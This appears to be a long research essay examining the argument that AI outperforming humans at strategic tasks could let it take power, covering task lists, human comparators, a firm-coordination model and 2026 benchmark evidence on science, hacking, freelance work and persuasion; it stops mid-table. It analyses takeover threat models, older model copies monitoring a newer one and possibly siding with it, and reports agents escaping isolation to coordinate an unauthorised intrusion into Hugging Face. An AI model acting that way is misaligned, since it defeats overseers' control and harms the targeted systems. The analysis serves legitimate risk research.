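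A company can also act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was based partly on expectations about later models, while the earlier judgement concerned only Mythos 5.2.

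### Tasks that count only because they bring victory

Computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* reports his argument that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such power. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to that between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

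The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI says the claim that greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power is too strong, or trivial if "intelligence" just means a kind of power.

A list of tasks can become trivial in the same way. In the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, one reader imagined a small agent on a laptop, without much money, and doubted that its existence would mean humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This definition makes it trivially true that a strategically superhuman agent can rival any human group. The risk argument needs a reason to think that skill at planning and persuasion leads to resources, and the definition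 doesn't provide one. It can still identify the point at which people should worry.

Carlsmith avoids circularity by not defining the dangerous system by its effects. In a footnote, he considers the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but decides not to use it because such a change is "the result, not the cause."

A list of strategically relevant tasks is circular if coming top on every task means winning by definition. Defining strategy as "overcoming opposition" creates this problem, because a system can only score highly by winning. Defining persuasion as success in negotiations with strangers avoids it, since a system could excel at those negotiations and still lose, for instance because its opponents own the power stations. Each task therefore needs a definition that lets a tester score it before any contest for power.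 The evidence that the tasks matter has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of companies and armies that gained on their rivals through better engineering or code-breaking.

### Tasks that a system could buy

The forum author gives the example of an AI system that is worse than people at physically solving a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade somebody to do it. Being worse at cube-solving, haircuts or plumbing doesn't make the system less powerful, even though a critic can always list such tasks to show that it fails to dominate.

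A list of tasks drawn up for another purpose may not pick out the strategically relevant ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. That definition suits a forecast about jobs. But a system could do most paid work and still be a poor military planner, or be a brilliant military planner and useless in most jobs. Sarma and colleagues find that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

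A defender of the argument could also pad the list of tasks in the machine's favour by adding chess, mental arithmetic and translation, even though its human opponents can use cheap computer programs for all three.

Skills can also sometimes substitute for one another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with superhuman skill at social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it, and that one with ordinary social skills could do the same with enough money, which it might earn or steal. On this view, intelligence amplification is important, but a system without it could use other skills or resources instead.

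However, the system can rely on buying work only if it has money and willing sellers, can tell good work from bad, and can make the purchase without revealing its plans. The sellers must also keep supplying it when it matters most. Hiring a cube-solver meets all these conditions. Hiring an engineer to keep a data centre running meets them on an ordinary day, but the engineer may stop work after learning that the system inside is trying to take power.

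### Physical work and trust

None of the three lists includes physical work, so a system could outperform people at every listed task and still depend on them for electricity, computer chips and repairs. The forum author accepts that this dependence would last for a while, writing that humans will probably lose the resources they need to survive once "our replacement actuators have been built". Actuators are the parts of machines that move things, so the author assumes that somebody will build enough robots to take over this physical work.

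Benthall finds that a system's ability to improve its predictions also depends partly on its surroundings. The system can make its calculations faster or more accurate by changing its own program, but it still needs better data, which it has to get by interacting with the world.

Trust is harder to put on a list of tasks because it is a position people give to a system, not a task at which the system excels. An official with authority over nuclear weapons can do enormous harm with ordinary abilities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold follows the same logic, since an AI system widely used inside an AI company might need only moderate skill to manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. If so, a system can be dangerous without outperforming the best humans, and even Carlsmith's generous condition would miss some dangerous systems. However, Anthropic's policy describes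 such sabotage as raising the odds of a later catastrophe, which is less than taking control.

People can also withdraw the trust that some skills depend on. Two readers of *Superintelligence 8* disagreed about an AI system that trades shares better than anyone else. One thought it could gather trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. The other replied that governments would close the stock markets permanently before letting a single trader become so dominant. Superhuman trading gives power only while other people honour the trades, so a defender of the argument who lists trading as a strategically relevant task has to explain why people would keep honouring them.

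### Lists that go out of date

Carlsmith warns that the power a task brings can change dramatically as society and technology change. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. The forum entry of that name notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

A skill can lose its value when everybody acquires it. Fast, accurate calculation once gave merchants and gunners an advantage, but now any phone provides it. Hacking could also lose its value if defenders use equally good AI systems to find and repair flaws first. New skills can also start to matter. The forum author mentions crowdfunding, which allowed a kind of cooperation that nobody could organise before.

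Part of Bostrom's list may already be out of date. Escaping confinement matters less for a system that a company has connected to its own code and computers, the situation Anthropic's sabotage threshold describes. A list is probably out of date when systems reach top scores on one of its tasks without anyone gaining power from it, or when someone gains power through a skill that isn't on the list.

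Lists also need correcting as their authors learn more. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that readers had found the February threshold for AI research ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant faster improvement in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the former. In May the company revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat more closely, and by July it had reached version 3.4. We can infer little from these revisions about how fast the world is changing, but anyone who relies on such a threshold has to give the version's date.

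### Testing a list of six

A defender of the capability dominance argument might list six tasks: strategy, persuasion, AI research, technology research, hacking, and running physical operations such as factories and transport. They could test each task by asking what power a system would lose if it were no better than an ordinary adult at that task but far better than any human at the other five.

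| Weak task | Power lost | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Choosing aims and timing, and answering opponents' moves over years | Human strategists, who would share control |
| Persuasion | Allies, willing workers and permission to operate | Money for some workers, hacking for some access |
| AI research | Improving itself and staying ahead of newer systems | Human AI researchers, if they cooperate |
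| Technology research | Weapons and tools that opponents lack | Existing technology, which opponents also have |
| Hacking | Computers and money that people refuse to hand over | Access that people grant willingly |
| Physical operations | Electricity, chips and repairs without human consent | Paid workers, while they keep working |

These answers are judgements, and a critic may dispute any of them. The case for including strategy is the strongest, because a system that relied on human strategists might be very dangerous when they used it, but it would not be a clear case of AI escaping human control.

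Which tasks are strategically relevant depends partly on whether the system is trying to gain power or to keep it. Paid workers might run the power stations during a quick seizure of control, but they could stop work the following week. Similarly, weakness at AI research might not hurt the system until another developer released a better one. A defender of the argument who leaves either task off the list therefore has to limit the claim to gaining power.

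Making money, which Bostrom included, would not qualify as a seventh entry. A system with the six skills could sell its inventions or advice, so it would lose little by lacking a separate talent for business.

Testing the tasks on the list one at a time can mislead when two of them can replace each other. A system that is bad at hacking may persuade people to give it access, and one that is bad at persuasion may break in. Each task looks dispensable when tested alone, but a system weak at both cannot get access either way. The defender therefore has to test pairs as well, and a list of six tasks has fifteen pairs. In this example, the defender can drop either hacking or persuasion from the list, but not both.

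## How to choose the humans the system is compared with

A defender who has settled on six tasks still has to say whose scores the system must beat. "Better than humans" could mean better than any of the following, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

- An average person.
- One expert.
- The best person at each task. Different people hold the top scores, so perhaps no single person meets this standard on more than one task.
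- The best organisation, such as a company, an army or a large research project.
- All of humanity acting together.
- Humans who use AI systems themselves.

The order is rough because experts can be worse than average outside their field. If a brilliant programmer negotiates worse than an average person, neither dominates the other, so a system could dominate either one without dominating both. An organisation can also do worse than one of its members, as Bostrom's example of real-time conversation shows. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), avoids this second problem by defining a human collective's performance as the best that any well-coordinated group from the whole human population could achieve, even if the best "group" for the task is one person. A system that beats such a collective at a task therefore also beats the best individual.

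### Which humans the main definitions mean

In his 2014 definition of superintelligence, Bostrom mentions only "humans", but elsewhere in the book he distinguishes individuals from groups. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, his chart of machine intelligence marks the human level and, above it, the level at which one AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

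Carlsmith's phrase "the best humans" most naturally means the best person at each task, but he counts nations and corporations as "human" agents elsewhere in the same work, so a reader could take the phrase to include organisations. He also notes that people who say "human-level AI" may mean the level of an average human, the best human or any human. A standard based on all of civilisation also seems unclear to him, partly because civilisation's abilities change over time.

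*Not all capabilities will be created equal* is more explicit and compares the system with "the best groups of humans". Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. At the other end of their range, artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

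| Term | Humans to match or beat | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence, in Bostrom's 1998 paper | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Advanced capability, in Carlsmith | The best humans | Some set of tasks that gives power |
| Strategically superhuman, in *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | The best groups | Strategic action in the real world |
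| Superpower, in Bostrom's 2014 book | The rest of civilisation | One task |
| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all tasks |

A system could meet Carlsmith's condition long before it counted as ASI. So two people who agree on the year "superhuman AI" will arrive may be predicting very different things.

### Changing the comparator halfway through

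The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagines machine brains that surpass "human brains" in general intelligence. It then concludes that the fate of "our species" would depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. The starting point concerns brains, which people have one each, while the conclusion concerns billions of people with governments and armies. Written out for capability dominance, the argument would be:

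1. The system outperforms the best person at every strategically relevant task.
2. Anything that outperforms humanity as a whole at those tasks can take power from humanity.
3. Therefore the system can take power from humanity.

The conclusion doesn't follow, but this is easy to miss if both premises say "outperforms humans". Müller and Cannon found the same kind of fault in how arguments for AI risk use the word "intelligence".

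*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate how much more a large group can do than one person. The project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, took part. On this account, anyone who expects a system somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

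AI Impacts also compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the American's advantage comes from what other people discovered, built and organised. The comparison with gorillas has the same weakness, because Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

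This is a good objection to the three-line argument, but it is only somewhat reassuring. AI systems can read much of what humanity has written down, and AI Impacts guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. They may lack the standing that lets a person make use of a society, such as legal rights, wages or a job with authority.

The AI side of the comparison may also be a group. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A critic who compares one copy with a whole society has also changed the comparison, in humans' favour.

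A defender can repair the argument by showing that the system outperforms humanity as a whole, which is a much stronger claim. Alternatively, the defender can keep comparing the system with the best individuals and add a premise about how it gets from outperforming them to outperforming everyone combined. Carlsmith does this explicitly and gives his premise about the growth of AI power-seeking its own probability. Defending such a premise requires explaining how abilities combine in groups, both of people and of AI copies.

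### A team that beats an AI its members cannot match

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that employ people, AI systems or both. Each worker has a capability vector, which lists a score for every productive task and a score for coordination, the ability to work well with others. In the main example, the tasks are coding and writing. On these two tasks, a coder scores (9, 1) and a writer scores (1, 9).

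A firm's profile is the average of its members' profiles, so a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has (5, 5), and one with three coders for every writer has (7, 3). The convex hull of the workers' profiles is the set of all averages that some mix of workers could produce. For coders and writers alone, it is the straight line between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its two average scores, which a low score pulls down sharply. A coder alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. The equal mix averages 5 on each skill, so it gets 2/(1/5 + 1/5) = 5. It scores higher because coders and writers cover each other's weaknesses, even though nobody's own skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

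Now add two AI systems, invented here for illustration, with scores of (4, 4) and (6, 6).

| | Coding | Writing | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Equal mix | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI at (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI at (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A tester who compared harmonic means one worker at a time would rate the AI at (4, 4) more than twice as good as either person. But the equal mix of workers dominates the AI, as does any firm in which coders make up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the staff.

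The AI at (6, 6) dominates the equal mix, but it dominates neither the coder nor the writer, because each is still better at their own task. A system can therefore beat a team's profile without beating every member's. But a system that is better than the best coder at coding and the best writer at writing also beats any mix of the two, because an average can't exceed the highest score that goes into it. In this model, the combined profile of the best person at each task, (9, 9), is thus a harder standard than any team's profile.

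### What averaging leaves out

That result depends on averaging people's scores, which is a strange way to describe a team. The writer's coding score of 1 lowers the firm's coding score as if the writer spent half the week programming. In an appendix, Imas and colleagues show that, leaving coordination aside, averaging corresponds to everyone spending equal time on every task. They also give a version of the model in which the firm assigns people to the tasks that suit them.

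Suppose a worker's output on a task is their score multiplied by the share of their time they spend on it. If the coder and the writer each split their time equally, the pair produces 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 units of coding and 5 of writing, with a harmonic mean of 5. If each does only their best task, the pair produces 9 units of each, with a harmonic mean of 9. Two copies of the AI at (6, 6) can produce at most 6 units of each. The AI dominates the averaged pair, but its two copies produce a third less than the same two people do when each specialises.

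Two identical copies with equal scores on both tasks would need more than 9 on each to win, which is the same as beating the best person at each task. Carlsmith's comparator can therefore stand in for a team of specialists when the work divides neatly and the two sides are equally large. Real work often doesn't divide neatly. The writer has to understand what the coder built, and a negotiator may have to judge a technical offer with no time to ask an engineer. The human pair would then produce less than 9, while copies with both skills would lose less by working alone.

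### Coordination and the four AI regimes

The model treats these costs of working together through the coordination score. If a firm has m workers with average coordination c, its output per worker is its competence multiplied by

> e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1).

The exponential factor represents the gains from dividing work, which rise quickly while a firm is small and then level off. The other factor represents the burden of dealing with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the firm grows if the coordination score c is below 1. Output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their output per worker is highest in a firm of six people. Higher competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size. Imas and colleagues concede that this formula is a little ad hoc.

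One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The twelve coders and writers produce the most, 165 units in total, when they are split into two mixed firms of six. The coordinators would rank last on tests of individual task skill because they score only 1 on each task, but they score 0.97 on coordination. Adding one coordinator to each firm lowers the firm's average skill but raises total output to 182 units.

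Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, while each person has a fallback worth 0.25 outside these firms. The firms sell into two markets, one with practically unlimited demand and a small one where demand runs out at 200 units. The model has four regimes. Minimal AGI at least matches the human averages for competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI is better than every human at both tasks. Supercooperative AI has a coordination score above 1, so a larger firm always produces more per copy. ASI is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

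| Regime | AI score on each task | AI coordination | Specialists employed (of 12) | Coordinators employed (of 2) | Specialist wage | Coordinator wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 12 | 2 | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 12 | 2 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 12 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 12 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

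The supercompetent AI comes closest to what Carlsmith describes because it beats the best humans at every productive task. But AI-only firms stay at about seven copies because the copies coordinate no better than under minimal AGI. Human coordinators now earn more than the specialists because each one makes a group of very capable copies more productive.

The supercooperative AI's success is more surprising, because it dominates neither kind of specialist. The coder is about five times as good at coding as the AI, yet one giant AI firm ends up with almost the whole of the larger market because its costs per unit keep falling as it adds copies. The threshold of 1 is an absolute level, so an AI can cross it without being better than any human at coordination. Human organisations in the example happen to fall short of it.

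All twelve specialists keep their jobs even under ASI because of comparative advantage, though their wage is barely above the fallback. Imas and colleagues stress that they describe only the region around the ASI threshold. Whether the specialists keep their jobs also depends on costs. In a separate calculation, Imas and colleagues raise the human fallback to 1, the price of running a copy of the AI, and give the AI a score of 4 for both coding and writing. The AI then replaces all twelve specialists once its coordination passes about 0.85, although the balanced human firms score higher on both tasks.

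This is a reason to add coordination among copies to the list of strategically relevant tasks. The six tasks tested earlier include persuading people but not working with other AI agents. A system that was mediocre at all six might still become powerful if a million copies of it could work together easily.

Current systems are some way from that. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that the output of a team of AI agents grows as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce about three to five times as much. They add that the estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner. They also describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and set up a message board in it. About 700 of them later joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

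Imas and colleagues present this as a coordination failure, since the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks. Someone worried about loss of control would draw a different conclusion, because hundreds of agents cooperated on something their operators had not authorised. Agents that are poor at dividing up a software project can still cooperate well enough to cause harm.

The model is a limited guide to such a conflict because it describes firms that compete by selling things, and it is not intended as a forecast. Rival firms in the model can't cut each other's telephone lines, but an opponent in a struggle for power might. If it separated the coder from the writer, it would face profiles of (9, 1) and (1, 9) again, so mosaic intelligence depends on secure communications. AI copies that rely on a network have a similar weakness, but a copy with balanced skills loses less when it is cut off.

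### Humans who use AI themselves

AI Impacts calls human-level capability "a moving target" because people facing a dangerous system would have AI tools of their own. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used the new image generators. AI Impacts claims that a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, but it doesn't infer that people will stay ahead.

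It also lists advantages that an agent might keep over a person with equivalent tools. Some abilities may not exist as tools, if training for them always produces agents. An agent can fit every step of a job to the final goal, while a tool works on one step without information about that goal. Using one's own ability is also smoother than operating a tool. For example, being quick at mental arithmetic helps with grocery shopping but matters little for a big financial decision, when anyone can take out a calculator. By this reasoning, people with tools could nearly keep up in advanced science but would lag in fast-changing strategic situations. This concession weakens the reassurance, since a struggle for power could well be such a situation.

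In the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, one reader pointed out that if AI tools strengthen the best human groups, the bar for "strategically superhuman" keeps rising, and AI might never cross it however powerful it became. The reader suggested that keeping the bar ahead of AI could be the most obvious way out of the danger. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but had little hope for it, because AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements, such as better planning tools or new ways of organising people. The exceptions the author named were changes to people themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces and "superbabies", children given exceptional abilities through genetic technology.

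Another reader expected AI strategists to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using many other AI capabilities. This reader was suspicious of the assumption that good strategy would quickly overwhelm all human efforts, but granted that a system with better strategy than humans and perhaps $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage."

Both sides are partly right, and they are partly discussing different periods. The author's reply shows why shared tools give people no lasting lead, but it doesn't show that an AI system would far outperform them, because people can copy the system's methods too. Whether it would depends largely on how much stronger each new system is than the tools people already have. Imas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which individuals with AI assistance matched the quality of two-person human teams. This is evidence that the tools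 help, but it doesn't show how assisted people would compare with a more advanced AI working alone.

A comparison with AI-equipped humans becomes useless if the humans can use any AI. Genewein and colleagues note that people could match ASI at any task by building ASI and giving it the task. To avoid this, they compare ASI with tens of thousands of experts who have only the technology of 2010. The fixed date lets evaluators apply the same standard years apart. But people who oppose an AI system in 2030 will have newer technology, so a system could pass this test and still lose to a well-equipped government.

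They also consider defining ASI as a system that does equally well with or without human help. This "human obsolescence" standard is probably harder to meet, since people may be able to improve even a very strong system's work. It also measures how much people can add when the system cooperates with them, and those same people may be no use against a system that doesn't.

A defender of the risk argument can avoid both difficulties by comparing the system with the people who would oppose it, equipped with the tools they would have at the time, other than the system itself. The defender then has to say which other AI systems to count on the human side. If a company uses a thousand copies of an older model to monitor its newest one, those copies strengthen the company as long as they report what they see. But if they join the newer model, as the agents in July 2026 joined one another, they should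 be counted with it.

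## How to test for dominance, and what the evidence shows in late 2026

Anyone can test the claim that an AI system dominates a group of people once its defender has named the people and the tasks. The claim consists of one prediction for each task, and a clear loss on any one task refutes it.

### Fixing the test before running it

The tester should write down the tasks, the human comparator and the scoring rule before collecting results. Otherwise either side can drop, merge or split tasks to suit the results. Publishing such a plan in advance is called preregistration.

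To compare AI with the best humans, testers have to identify those humans using data separate from the comparison itself. Whoever comes top in a single round is usually both good and lucky, so the winning score overstates the winner's ability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) avoided this by holding a preliminary tournament and inviting only about the top tenth of 1,154 online workers to compete against AI in the main experiment. The best AIs also need to be selected on separate data. In the tournament described in *FutureEval spring results*, the forecasting platform Metaculus chose its ten best AI forecasters on one set of questions and compared them with people on another.

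Many AI tests have no human score for comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks, most of them for AI systems that answer questions about images. Only 49 report a human baseline, meaning people's results on the same test, and only one of those 49 states a time limit. Unless the time limit is stated, a reader can't tell whether people got a question wrong because it was too hard or because they were rushed. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how their test differed from the AI system's, or explain why there is no human baseline.

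Such differences can make a result hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for immigration. Others discussed the subject with a chatbot, which wrote 614 words in a typical conversation. The chatbots shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points and the video by 0.135. This is a reasonable comparison of two campaign methods, but it is weak evidence about who argues better, because the person in the video couldn't reply to viewers.

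"Equal time and tools" is harder to apply when one competitor works much faster. People and AI systems should have the same information, internet access and chance to prepare. Slowing the AI system to human speed helps show whether it is more skilful per message. But a test of power should also let it run at full speed, since its opponents could not limit its speed.

### Average, reliability or cost

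The choice of score can decide the result. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recruited ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's computer network, with the university's permission. Several AI systems searched the same network of about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues compared what the people and their own system, ARTEMIS, had found after ten hours. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS did well on most scores but badly on one:

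| Score | ARTEMIS | Professionals ahead of it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 1 |
| Seriousness of the weaknesses | 54 | 1 |
| Technical complexity | 41.2 | 2 |
| Share of reports that were valid | 82% | 9 |

The last row would matter less to an attacker, who loses only some time on a false lead, than to a company paying for a security review. Running a power station would need a different score, because one serious failure could outweigh a hundred good days.

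Testers can also score cost. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. Equal time doesn't mean equal labour, because ARTEMIS had nearly three sub-agents working at once on average. A tester who wants to compare humans and AI on equal budgets has to say so in advance.

### Passing every test

Suppose the tester runs a statistical test on each of six tasks. The system passes a task if a system with no real lead would show a lead that large at most 2.5% of the time. The tester declares strict dominance only if the system passes all six. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

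The 2.5% limit also applies to the whole procedure. If the system doesn't strictly dominate the humans, it has no real lead on at least one task. To be declared dominant, it would have to pass that task by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The tester therefore doesn't need to correct for running six tests, though a correction would be necessary if passing any one of them counted as success.

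The intersection-union test has a high risk of missing real dominance. *Power and sample size for clinical trials* deals with trials in which a treatment has to work on several outcomes. It shows that the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, is never higher than the power of the weakest individual test and is usually lower. With 90% power on each of six independent tasks, the chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

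| Tasks | Chance of detecting real dominance, with 90% power on each | Power needed on each for 90% overall | Participants needed per task, relative to a single-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% | 1.36 |
| 6 | 53% | 98.3% | 1.58 |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 1.94 |

The drug industry has long faced this problem. Offen's *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* reports that regulators have required some treatments to succeed on several outcomes, each at the 2.5% level, and that the loss of power depends on how correlated the outcomes are. If the results on all six tasks always rose and fell together, the power would stay at 90%. Whatever the correlation, the power can't fall below 40%, because each task has a 10% chance of failure, so the chance of failing at least one is at most 60%.

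Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against dominance. A tester should record the result on each task as "above the humans", "below the humans" or "not shown". "Not shown" applies when the result is close, the sample is small, or no human score exists.

A critic who wants to prove that the system loses somewhere has the opposite problem. If the system and the humans are equal on six independent tasks, the humans still have a 14% chance of appearing significantly better on at least one. The critic can correct for this by dividing the 2.5% limit by six, which requires stronger evidence on the losing task.

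Strict dominance is also easier to test than dominance with ties allowed, because no finite sample can show that two competitors are exactly equal. A tester can show at most that the system doesn't trail the humans by more than a stated margin.

Related methods compare AI systems with one another. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2022) compares classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, on many data sets and several measures of quality. It ranks one classifier above another only if the first does at least as well on average under every way of valuing the scores that respects their known order. Some pairs stay unranked, as under simple dominance.

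### Science

Theoretical physicists have produced some of the best evidence on research skill. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and solving the resulting equations numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

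OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and 46 when it could not. With web access, it cost about $2.30 a problem. None of the four other systems tested solved the one problem it missed with web access, so in that condition it dominated them, solving every problem that any of them solved. Each system attempted the set only once under each condition, so luck may have affected the results.

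No group of physicists took the test. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so a human baseline would need a panel of specialists, each working in their own area. The closest available comparison is with the experts who set the problems. In several cases GPT-6 Astra's answer differed from the expert's, and the expert then found a mistake in the original solution. This is a good reason to think that the system calculates about as reliably as the specialists do, but it can't replace a measured human score.

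Calculation is also only one part of research. Researchers have to choose a question worth answering, turn it into a calculation, and often replace it with an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues find current AI systems poor at this, though they call this an impression they can't quantify. A defender who lists "scientific research" as one task has to include these skills in its score.

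Chandra and colleagues list famous open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The solution, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Another problem on the list is the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns the exact point at which randomly placed links start to form an infinite network.

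AI systems' work on a famous open problem can be compared with that of everyone who has ever tried to solve it, with no time limit. AI systems have done better than all of these people on such problems. Scoring mathematics as a whole this way would require a list of problems fixed in advance and a record of the successes and failures of both humans and AI systems.

### Hacking

The most recent result comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network and, unlike the institute's earlier ones, has no weak route deliberately left in place. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’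 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is impressive, but a system that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same record. The conditions also helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned.

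Nobody has published a human score for Zero Energy. Some news reports compared the model's fastest run, which took just over five hours, with five months of human work, but Thesis9 points out that five months was how long it took to build the network. The AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for an earlier, easier simulated network.

Other tests of the same generation of models had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risks to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters more on a network with people watching it, and Zero Energy had no one watching.

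In this evidence, only Lin and colleagues' study compares AI with measured human performance. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. If it had been exactly as good as a typical professional, its chance of finishing first or second among eleven competitors would have been 2 in 11, or 18%. The study therefore doesn't establish a lead even over the typical professional, and it used AI models from 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but people would also have newer tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and technical users found harder hacking puzzles very difficult in eight hours with chatbots from August 2025. Users without any expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents, so a human baseline from 2025 is a poor guide to what people and AI can do together today.

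### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid human professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

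Unlike the physics and hacking tests, the index compares AI systems with humans, since every project comes with a professional's work. If an AI system matched the professionals, evaluators would rate its work at least as good about half the time or more, because ties count in its favour. The best system scores 41.3%, which is still below the professionals but far closer than a year earlier.

This score doesn't account for cost or speed. A client might prefer a slightly worse result delivered in an hour for a few dollars, so a system could take over much of the market before it reached 50%. Freelance work is also only a rough proxy for any of the strategically relevant tasks. It comes closest to economic productivity, which Bostrom included.

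### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best could win £1,000. The competitive debaters also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

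| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
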